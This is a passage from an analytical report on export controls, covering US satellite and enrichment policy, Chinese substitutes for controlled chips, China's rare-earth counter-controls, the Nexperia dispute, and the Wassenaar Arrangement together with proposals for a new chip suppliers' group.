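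Timing is a further problem. Manufacturers' revenue is counted in the year of launch, usually two or three years after the order. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered while ITAR still applied, and many of those launched in 1999–2001 were ordered under the looser Commerce rules. But about half of the fall in revenue share had happened by 1999–2001. The stricter rules can't explain much of that half, except through cancelled orders or satellites that customers could not launch.

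The collapse of telecommunications investment after 2000 also hurt American manufacturers, and some European governments preferred European suppliers. In the 2007 survey, companies identified 59 types of product that faced foreign competition. They called licensing a pivotal factor in 63 per cent of them and cited cost in 37 per cent. The companies wanted looser rules, so they may have exaggerated the effect of licensing.

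The same survey gives a rough estimate of that effect. Companies said the ITAR process had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, or about $588 million a year. World revenue from making satellites averaged about $10 billion a year in 2002–06. If all the lost sales had been satellites, they would have added about 6 percentage points to the American share, less than a third of the 21-point fall. The true figure could be lower because some of the lost sales were for other products, or higher because companies could not count customers who never asked for a price.

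Hoffner goes further and calls the effect of ITAR-free satellites overstated. By his figures, the American share of satellite revenue was back at 69 per cent in 2013, when ITAR still applied. This is good evidence that the rules did not permanently ruin American manufacturers. However, the figures include government satellites, so Pentagon orders can raise the American share even if no foreign customers return. Parts suppliers may also have lost business for longer. In a Commerce Department survey that Hoffner cites, 257 respondents said US rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out American space products or avoid buying them.

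China's response was more lasting. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers after 1999, and no orders for satellites subject to US export rules. China also developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

### Enrichment after 1974

Buyers of nuclear fuel could escape US consent rights without redesigning anything, by having their uranium enriched outside the United States. This did not work if the United States had supplied their reactor.

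In the early 1970s three American plants did nearly all the uranium enrichment for buyers outside the communist bloc. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran them, stopped signing new contracts because it had committed all their planned capacity. It also made some existing contracts conditional, including those for two planned Brazilian reactors. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

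Buyers of enriched uranium had three main alternatives to the United States. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges. France led Eurodif, a consortium formed with other European countries in 1973 and later joined by Iran. Its plant at Tricastin in southern France started production in 1979 and could eventually supply about 90 large reactors. The Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s the American share of the non-communist market had fallen to about half, and Eurodif had most of the rest.

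These dates rule out the 1978 Act as the original cause. Urenco and Eurodif existed before the United States stopped taking orders, and Eurodif was building its plant before the Act imposed stricter conditions. European governments wanted their own supply for commercial reasons and for independence, and the US refusal of new orders confirmed their fear of relying on one seller.

By the 1980s, utilities had cancelled so many reactors that the United States had too much enrichment capacity, and it stopped production at its Oak Ridge plant in 1985. A shortage of capacity therefore cannot explain the sales it lost in that decade. The Act may have driven some customers away, but a comparison of Europe and Japan suggests that its effect was small. European utilities bought much less from the United States than before, even though annual waivers exempted Euratom from the new consent terms until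 the mid-1990s. Japan needed American consent for reprocessing and still had most of its uranium enriched in the United States.

Price and long-term contracts are better explanations. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which needs roughly fifty times as much electricity as centrifuges, and power had become expensive. Eurodif used the same method, but its shareholders had committed to buying its output. The United States closed its last diffusion plant in 2013. Around 2020, Russia had about 45 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, Urenco about 30 per cent, and Orano, the French company that took over Eurodif's business, about 12 per cent.

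### What Chinese companies have replaced

Utilities and satellite operators could usually find another foreign supplier, but Chinese companies facing the chip controls often could not, because the rules also covered the foreign alternatives. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut off its foreign chip supply the next year. Huawei's main business was at stake, so replacing that supply was worth almost any cost.

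Huawei started with products that did not need the best chips. It built mobile network stations with 28-nanometre chips instead of 7-nanometre ones, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. (The numbers are industry names for chip generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) It also replaced Google's Android with its own operating system. In 2023 it released the Mate 60 phone, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

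*Hard Then, Harder Now* says the phone contained no US technology, which is true only in the narrow sense that Huawei had removed the American chips from it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that SMIC had made the processor with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the processor could still count as a foreign direct product. For the same reason, BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI processors risked breaking US rules. Such a warning may deter a buyer in Malaysia, but it means little to a Chinese company buying from another Chinese company.

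Huawei has had more difficulty making AI processors in quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. By comparison, the median estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, and many of those were more powerful. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's figure.

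Even these numbers overstate what China could make alone. In 2025, TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study them, found TSMC chips and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in samples of the 910C. Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* recounts that Washington had already ordered a Taiwanese manufacturer to stop sending certain advanced chips to Chinese customers after one of its products turned up in a Huawei processor. Huawei was therefore partly using up a stock of foreign parts. It said in September 2025 that its next processors would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

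SMIC has kept improving its chips but remains behind the leaders. *Hard Then, Harder Now* credits it with 5-nanometre chips, but TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor released in late 2025 and found it clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC and Samsung had been selling since 2020. SMIC also discards a larger share of its output. Producing advanced chips with DUV machines is possible but expensive, and the factories depend on foreign machines they bought before the rules tightened.

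Chinese toolmakers now supply over a quarter of their home market, by Bernstein's estimate, and have done best in etching, cleaning and depositing layers on the wafer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. A factory manager might prefer a better American machine on commercial grounds, but the state expects the next US rule to make it unavailable.

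Lithography is the largest gap. The same month, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei is developing lithography machines at a large research centre and has recruited former employees of ASML and American toolmakers.

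American chip design software has also been difficult to replace. Students at Tsinghua University's chip school told a researcher quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that they still used programs from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, through special licences or unofficial channels. Easy access to these programs makes developing Chinese substitutes less urgent.

### European, Japanese and Korean suppliers

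Published claims that other countries' chip companies are cutting US content have little evidence behind them and are mostly predictions. Legal 500 says companies can escape the foreign direct product rule by excluding American components, but it overlooks production tools and names no company that has succeeded. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a similar warning about chips, but its evidence is about satellites.

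Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have little reason to pay for redesign while their exemption from the US rule on chipmaking machines lasts. South Korean toolmakers have no exemption, so they have a stronger reason to redesign, but the single-chip test leaves them with few suppliers of suitable chips. ASML would also have to replace American technology that it owns, because its subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in California for ASML's machines.

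*Nikkei Asia* reported in August 2025 that TSMC was doing the opposite, removing Chinese machines from its most advanced production lines, partly because it feared a proposed US law against chipmakers that use Chinese equipment. TSMC had far more to lose from US penalties than from dropping a few Chinese suppliers.

The MATCH Act could change whether Dutch and Japanese companies benefit from removing US content by ending their exemption. Replacing American parts would help a toolmaker avoid US control if officials enforced the act by restricting components, but not if they claimed jurisdiction over its machines directly. Even then, the company would be less vulnerable if the US government cut off its supplies as a punishment.

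## China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

Foreign chipmakers depend on American machines, but they and many other manufacturers also depend on Chinese metals. China accounted for 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium production in 2025 and 36 per cent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the largest producer of germanium. Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and germanium into infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in car motors and missiles working at high temperatures.

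Since 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has used this position to impose counter-controls, which are export restrictions that answer another state's restrictions.

### From licences to a ban

| Chinese step | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium, from 1 August | The Dutch government published its rule on chipmaking machines three days earlier |
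| 3 December 2024: near-total ban on sales of several materials to the United States | BIS tightened its chip controls the day before |
| 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | New US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect that day |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | President Trump announced worldwide tariffs two days earlier |
| 9 October 2025: six notices, one covering foreign-made goods | BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries ten days earlier |

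The licence requirement for gallium and germanium applied to every destination. It let officials see who was buying, and they could delay or refuse a sale without announcing an embargo.

The December 2024 ban targeted only the United States. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes its two main clauses. The first forbids exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military purposes. Under the second, MOFCOM generally refuses to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States, and checks buyers of graphite more strictly. The notice also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed such Chinese goods on to American buyers in breach of the ban.

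In April 2025 MOFCOM again required licences for exports to all destinations. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, in forms from oxides to finished magnets, and took effect the day it was published. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*, electronic products made from the magnets need no licence. This exemption gives manufacturers a reason to build motors and speakers in China, where they can use the magnets without an export licence.

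### The October 2025 rules

The notices of 9 October went much further, because one required foreign companies to obtain Chinese licences for trade between two other countries. MOFCOM relied on Article 49 of a regulation on dual-use exports in force since December 2024. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls this the first use of such power in China's export control system. It also points out that Article 49 sets no minimum for Chinese content, which means MOFCOM chose the threshold itself.

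*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign exporters to get a licence if an export met any of three tests. The content test covered certain foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets (blocks of metal that chip factories use to coat wafers) if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. It also covered parts containing such magnets.

The technology test covered listed rare-earth goods made abroad with Chinese methods for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), requires only that the technology be Chinese, although a widely used English translation suggests that the rare earths themselves also had to be Chinese. The third test covered listed goods of Chinese origin that a foreign owner wanted to re-export.

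MOFCOM would in principle refuse any application that involved a foreign military user, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or an increase in "military potential". It would also refuse buyers on its control list or watch list, and their subsidiaries. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for either. It would also decide case by case on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Exports for medical emergencies and disaster relief would need only a report within ten working days.

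| Test | US rules | Chinese rules of October 2025 | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Controlled US content above 25% of value for most destinations | Listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% | The Chinese threshold is far lower but covers a short list of goods |
| Production | Certain goods made with US technology, software or essential equipment | Rare-earth goods made with Chinese technology | The Chinese rule has no equipment test |
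| Ownership | Licence needed if listed organisations together own at least 50% | Refusal in principle if a listed organisation owns at least 50% | The Chinese text says nothing about adding up several owners' stakes |
| Military users | Restrictions for certain countries, including China | Refusal in principle for every foreign military | The Chinese rule makes no exception for friendly states |
| Advanced chips | Licences to supply chipmaking in China, which BIS mostly refuses | Case-by-case decisions for chipmaking anywhere outside China | The Chinese rule covers more countries but is more lenient |

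The gap between the 0.1 and 25 per cent thresholds is less extreme than it looks, because rare earths are usually such a tiny part of a product's cost that a 25 per cent threshold would have exempted almost everything. But the 0.1 per cent threshold also makes traces of Chinese metal legally important to companies that never bought anything from China, and these companies may not know where their supplier's supplier bought its dysprosium.

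To address this problem, MOFCOM required each seller to give the next buyer a statement declaring the Chinese share and explaining the licence requirement. BIS already had a similar certificate for its own rules.

### A German magnet in a Korean motor

Suppose a German company makes a magnet that sells for €10 and contains €0.40 of Chinese dysprosium (both prices are invented). Because the Chinese material accounts for 4 per cent of the magnet's price, the company needs a licence from MOFCOM to sell it to a motor manufacturer in South Korea. The company must submit its application documents in Chinese and tell its customer about the 4 per cent. If the customer makes motors for missiles, MOFCOM will in principle refuse the licence.

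The Korean company builds the magnet into a €200 motor. The dysprosium now accounts for 0.2 per cent of the motor's value, and the motor is a part containing a listed magnet, so the company needs its own licence to export it to Brazil. If the motor sold for more than €400, the dysprosium's share would fall below the threshold. The company would not need a licence under this notice to sell the €200 motor to a customer in China.

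If the German company switched to Australian dysprosium, the content test would no longer apply, but the technology test still would if the company used a Chinese process to make the magnet. To avoid the controls entirely, the company would need both metal and know-how from outside China, or a design without dysprosium or terbium. An American content rule with the usual 25 per cent threshold would not have covered the magnet or the motor.

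MOFCOM suspended the content and technology tests three weeks before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. Only the test for goods of Chinese origin applied, for about a month, so there is no record of whether companies in Germany or South Korea would have obeyed. MOFCOM could not have inspected their factories, but it could have cut off their supplies, which is also the main threat behind the US rules.

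### Prices, shortages and new mines

China's licensing of its own exports was enough to stop some production abroad. Chinese officials have 45 working days to decide on an application, and many manufacturers didn't have enough magnets in stock to last that long. China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May 2025, 74 per cent below the previous May, according to Chinese customs figures. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, said in early June that officials had granted only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications filed since April. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki temporarily stopped making its Swift model in Japan. After American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes that month and to more than 6,000 in August.

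Yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat, was still scarce more than a year later. Japan received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide in September 2026, compared with 51,000 a year earlier, according to figures collected by OilPrice. Argus Media, a price-reporting agency, put the European price at about $1.15 million a tonne, roughly 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144. A licence system drives prices apart because metal that cannot be exported adds to supply inside China. The consultancy Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* reports that prices in China weakened after the April 2025 controls, when foreign orders fell. Yttrium is an extreme case, but a price gap of this size raises costs for foreign factories, gives their Chinese competitors an advantage and rewards smugglers.

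Germanium cost nearly $5,000 a kilogram in September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, up from just over $1,000 at the start of 2023. China's ban on sales to the United States caused shortages there and led some companies to bring in material through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Like US chip controls, China's counter-controls could be evaded through third countries, where buyers could still obtain the restricted goods.

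New suppliers have been slow to appear. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025 but does not plan to produce yttrium there until 2028. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

Another October notice, number 62, could have made such projects harder. It required licences to export rare-earth technology and barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign mines and refineries without permission, as UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) explains. The United States had applied a similar ban to Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* reports that MP Materials received help from a Chinese company, Shenghe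 Resources, when it redeveloped its mine in 2017.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

Until September 2025, a listed Chinese company could keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the Entity List. BIS closed this route that month, before the October notices, with the 50 per cent ownership test in its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (the affiliates rule).

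National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the test concerns ownership, not control, so it does not cover a company whose only listed shareholder owns 49 per cent and appoints most of the board. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), when several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies, even if it belongs to the smallest owner. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake but cannot determine its size must investigate further or apply for a licence.

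The day after MOFCOM published its notices, Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Jamieson Greer, his trade representative, called the rules a "global supply chain power grab". Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. MOFCOM suspended all six October notices on 7 November and the clause restricting mineral sales to the United States on 9 November, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) recounts. BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November. Each suspension was to last about a year.

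When the year ended, both governments postponed again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in September 2026 that the truce would continue to 10 January 2027. BIS extended its suspension to that date on 5 November 2026, and MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October notices to the same date on 9 November. On 24 November, MOFCOM postponed the mineral restrictions until 27 January.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
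|---|---|
| China's licences for gallium, germanium and seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| China's wider ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 notices, including the rule on foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

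Neither the United States nor China has repealed the rules it suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the US rule's text remains in place and that BIS has not considered the public comments on it. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had extended a suspension of restrictions specific to the United States and kept its general licensing system.

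Both governments have grounds to complain about the truce. On 6 November Bessent demanded that China immediately honour its Busan commitments, including those on rare earths. UDN cites an unnamed think tank's finding that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan, but the figure is hard to judge without the baseline. China says the US rule of November 2026 on AI chips and data centres broke the two leaders' understandings, and has threatened countermeasures.

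The truce also changes the supplier's calculation. In the earlier example, the leading power refused a sale worth 10 because it valued refusing at 12, even with a rival selling. If the buyer can retaliate by withholding minerals, and the harm exceeds 2, the same government would allow the sale. Extraterritorial rules are especially vulnerable to this pressure because one government makes them and can withdraw them in a week. China would have to press many governments to change a shared list, though under a consensus rule it would need only one of them to block a new entry.

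### Nexperia

The company worst affected by the two sets of rules was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers buy in very large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought Nexperia in 2018. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule would automatically have restricted Nexperia too.

Dutch court papers show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions. It denied acting under American pressure and said it was concerned about bad management and the loss of technology. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang the following week.

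On 4 October China stopped exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda had to halt production of some cars, and companies including Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. China did not need an extraterritorial rule, because the goods were on its own territory.

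The Busan truce removed the original pressures. China eased its export block, the United States suspended the affiliates rule, and the Dutch government gave up its special powers in November. But Nexperia stayed divided. Its Dutch headquarters stopped supplying silicon wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese arm found substitutes in China. Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, reports Chinese claims that headquarters planned to move 90 per cent of production sourcing outside China by mid-2026.

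In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an inquiry into Nexperia. It found signs that a director had changed strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. By November Nexperia was claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials were meanwhile looking for investors who might buy a stake.

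The affiliates rule caused only part of this, since the Dutch government and Nexperia's European managers had their own complaints about Zhang. But the rule gave them a deadline, and China's response hurt carmakers in Japan and Germany that had no part in the dispute. Two governments suspended their rules within days of each other, but Nexperia, which they had helped to divide, was still in court a year later.

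### Retaliation or a system China wanted anyway

The dates suggest that China's controls were retaliatory. Every major Chinese step followed a foreign one within days, and the ownership clause of October 2025 closely copied a rule that BIS had just issued. MOFCOM's spokesperson defended the notices in SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* as "an internationally common practice". On this view, the United States gave China both a model for such rules and a reason to use them, and Washington's objections to the October notices resembled Europe's objections to the pipeline sanctions of 1982.

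China had used rare earths to put pressure on another country long before the chip controls. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. Traders then reported that shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped, and the disruption lasted about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and later studies of Japanese import data disagree about how much trade was lost. Japan responded by investing in Lynas and other suppliers, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. China was also limiting exports to all countries through quotas, which it dropped in 2015 after losing a WTO case.

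It then built a legal system based on national security, which is harder to challenge there. MOFCOM published a draft export control law in 2017 that already included a content test for foreign-made goods. The final law, which took effect in December 2020, left out the test but allowed China to hold foreigners liable for violations and to take reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls. The regulation containing Article 49 followed four years later. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (2025) see the October notices as both a targeted reply to recent US measures and a further stage in building China's own system.

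Their view fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Retaliation explains the timing, and the measures China suspended in November 2025 were mostly responses to Washington. It explains less well why China kept the April licences in force after the truce, when it had already used them to obtain concessions. Nor does it explain why China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users in January 2026, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan, since Japan had not tightened its chip controls that month. If Washington withdrew its extraterritorial rules, China would lose its best argument for the October notices but would probably keep the licences.

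## Shared lists without a universal veto, and proposals for a chip suppliers' group

Washington and Beijing both wrote rules for foreign companies without first getting consent from those companies' governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, makes decisions by consensus. Its list includes some chipmaking machines, but Russia is a member and can veto any addition. Since 2022 other members have worked around the veto by adding the same items to their national lists. Some American specialists want to found a new group without Russia or China.

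### The Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM's seventeen members agreed in November 1993 to close the committee and set up a new body, which became the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Arrangement's account of its origins, in March 1994 they brought in six countries that had cooperated with COCOM, including Sweden and Switzerland. Russia and four former Soviet allies followed in September 1995. The first plenary opened in April 1996, but the members suspended it because they could not agree on everything. They finished it in July, by which time there were 33 founding members.

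Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), the group "will not be directed against any state or group of states". According to Lind and Mastanduno, most founders had countries such as North Korea and Iran in mind. Members decide by consensus what goes on the list and who may join, but each government decides alone whether to license a sale. COCOM's members, by contrast, needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive goods.

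EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list when a Chinese company ordered one from ASML, but members cannot block one another's licences, as The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) points out. Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale.

Wassenaar members also notify each other when they refuse a licence, but their duties are lighter than in the NSG. A member need not consult anyone before it approves a sale that another has refused. It has up to 60 days to report the approval, and must do so only for the more sensitive items. The notices cover only sales to non-members, so a government that refuses to sell something to Russia, which is a member, need not tell the group. France, Russia and Ukraine stated in a footnote that they regarded the dual-use list as a reference to help them choose what to control.

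### How list updates stalled

Members could still agree on chip technology in December 2021, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They agreed to four new controls that month, including one on software for designing the newest type of transistor. KPMG's *U.S. revision of CCL and EAR to implement controls on technologies* (2022) reports that the United States adopted all four in August 2022.

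After the invasion, the larger proposals failed. The encyclopedia entry *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists three that Russia opposed: one on quantum computers, a Dutch one on chipmaking equipment and an American one on AI chips. Governments fear that powerful quantum computers could break common forms of encryption.

The group kept making smaller changes to its lists, but it could no longer add the items that most of its members considered urgent. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes "at least limited updates" in 2023. According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, members changed the entries on intrusion software and network surveillance in December 2024 but could not agree on quantum computers. They issued revised lists again in December 2025.

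Besides Russia, the group faced another obstacle in March 2025, when the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. If US staff returned to the meetings, Russia could still veto decisions, but technical discussions can be useful even without a joint decision. SIPRI notes that governments used the group to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that the EU and individual countries later adopted.

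### Matching national lists

Quantum computers show how this worked. The table gives the month in which each list began to require export licences for them.

| Country or bloc | Licence required from |
|---|---|
| France | March 2024 |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 |
| Canada | July 2024 |
| Japan | September 2024 |
| United States | September 2024 |
| European Union | November 2025 |

The Netherlands' earlier national rules focused on chipmaking equipment. Since November 2025, the country has had to apply the EU entry, like every other member state.

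The lists define controlled quantum computers in much the same way. They cover machines with at least 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and an error rate below a set limit, which is less strict for larger machines. In July 2024 *New Scientist* reported that several governments had adopted identical thresholds and would not explain how they had chosen them. Governments can therefore agree a list quietly, but companies and scientists have little chance to question it.

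The American rule, set out in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 6 September 2024. It also covers some advanced chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors and 3D printers for metal parts. Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, BIS presumes it will approve sales to close partners and refuse sales to China and Russia, and judges the rest case by case.

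The rule created an exception for "implemented export controls". If another country has an equivalent control on an item, American companies can ship the item there without a licence. BIS decides which countries qualify for each item and lists them in a table. The exception also covers trade among these countries and transfers within them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*.

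Suppose countries A and B both qualify for an exemption from US licensing for quantum computers. An American company can sell a machine to a laboratory in A, and the laboratory can resell it to a university in B, without a US licence for either sale. To sell the machine to a Chinese company, the laboratory needs permission from both its own government and BIS.

Barker, in *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*, calls this a "new plurilateral control regime", meaning one limited to a small group of countries. It has no charter or vote, and Russia cannot block it. A government that dislikes an entry can leave it off its own list without stopping the others, but it then misses out on the exception for that item. South Korea was not in the first version of the table, so its buyers had to wait for US licences that Japanese competitors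 did not need. The disadvantage was modest, since BIS would normally approve the sales, but it gave Seoul a reason to match the American list.

The workaround still depends heavily on the United States, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alone judges whether another country's control is equivalent and can change the table. The 2018 Act also requires BIS to seek to add these items to the multilateral list, so under US law the workaround supplements the Wassenaar Arrangement rather than replacing it.

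Matching lists also do little to align decisions on individual licences. Even when two countries list the same machine, one can approve a sale that the other has refused. Wassenaar's system of notices does not help, because it covers only items on the group's own list. Close partners can share information about their licence decisions privately, and may prefer to, because Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has used the group's exchanges to gather intelligence.

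The EU took the largest step away from the Russian veto. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that on 8 September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing chips to the EU's export control list. The European Parliament had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 15 November.

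The EU had normally copied its list from the supplier groups. Its dual-use regulation lets the Commission add items within the commitments that member states have accepted in those groups, so the Commission seems to have treated agreement among nearly all Wassenaar members as enough. The update gave 27 countries a single text about 20 months after France had acted alone, though national officials still decide on each licence.

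Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain alliance, requires less of its members. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration in December 2025, and the Netherlands joined in 2026. Signatories promise to cooperate on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, has no control list and does not require signatories to refuse a sale. The Dutch government could therefore join the alliance and oppose the MATCH Act without contradicting itself.

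### "COCOM's daughter"

Kevin Wolf, the former US official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *COCOM's daughter?* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022), published less than three months after the invasion of Ukraine. American allies had long answered requests for wider controls by saying that their laws covered little beyond the existing groups' lists. Within weeks of the invasion, they changed those laws to restrict exports of ordinary commercial goods to Russia. Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments gave it a charter, regular meetings and a place in national law.

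They proposed to begin with a common statement of the controls that allies had already imposed on Russia. The members would then write a charter and quickly agree on a first new control, probably on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes, which include China. Later the group could address China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, the security of supply chains, and the use of commercial technology to violate human rights. It would also list weapons-related goods whose listing Russia had blocked elsewhere, and the existing groups would continue.

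The table compares their plan with the two arrangements already in use.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Matching national lists | Wolf and Weinstein's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 states, including Russia | Countries with controls that BIS considers equivalent | An unnamed core of "techno-democracies" |
| Voting rule | Consensus | None, as each government decides for itself | Left open |
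| Scope | Arms and related dual-use goods | A few advanced technologies | Also named countries, buyers and uses |
| Enforcement | National | National, with loss of the US exception for countries that do not match | National but coordinated, with more staff |
| Compensation for lost sales | None | Fewer US licences | Easier trade among members and relief from most US extraterritorial rules |

To join, a government would need legal power to control items outside the existing lists and to restrict exports to particular countries, including China and Russia. Members would also have to harmonise their licensing policies, since countries with matching lists can still license exports differently. These requirements could close some of the gaps that Wolf later found in the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023.

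The missing voting rule would be a serious problem for chips. The Dutch government could keep any new lithography machine off the list under consensus, while majority voting would let countries that make no such machines close ASML's largest foreign markets at no cost to themselves. The group might instead require agreement only from governments whose companies make the item. That would stop countries with nothing to sell from delaying a decision, as several did over India's nuclear waiver. The Netherlands would keep its veto over lithography, but it has one in practice as long as Dutch officials issue the licences.

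Members would also get little compensation for lost sales. Easier trade between Germany and Japan would not replace Chinese orders, and Wolf and Weinstein do not propose payments to companies that lose business. Relief from US extraterritorial rules is worth more, but it only removes a penalty that the United States created. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit chip technology exports to China only "under significant duress". A government that joins mainly to escape American pressure has less reason to stay if the pressure eases.

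Wolf and Weinstein tell industry that common rules would put competitors on an equal footing, and that companies which oppose them will face blunter American controls instead. The first point applies mostly to American toolmakers, which already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker benefits from the present inequality and would lose that advantage under common rules.

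### Would a formal group force states to choose sides?

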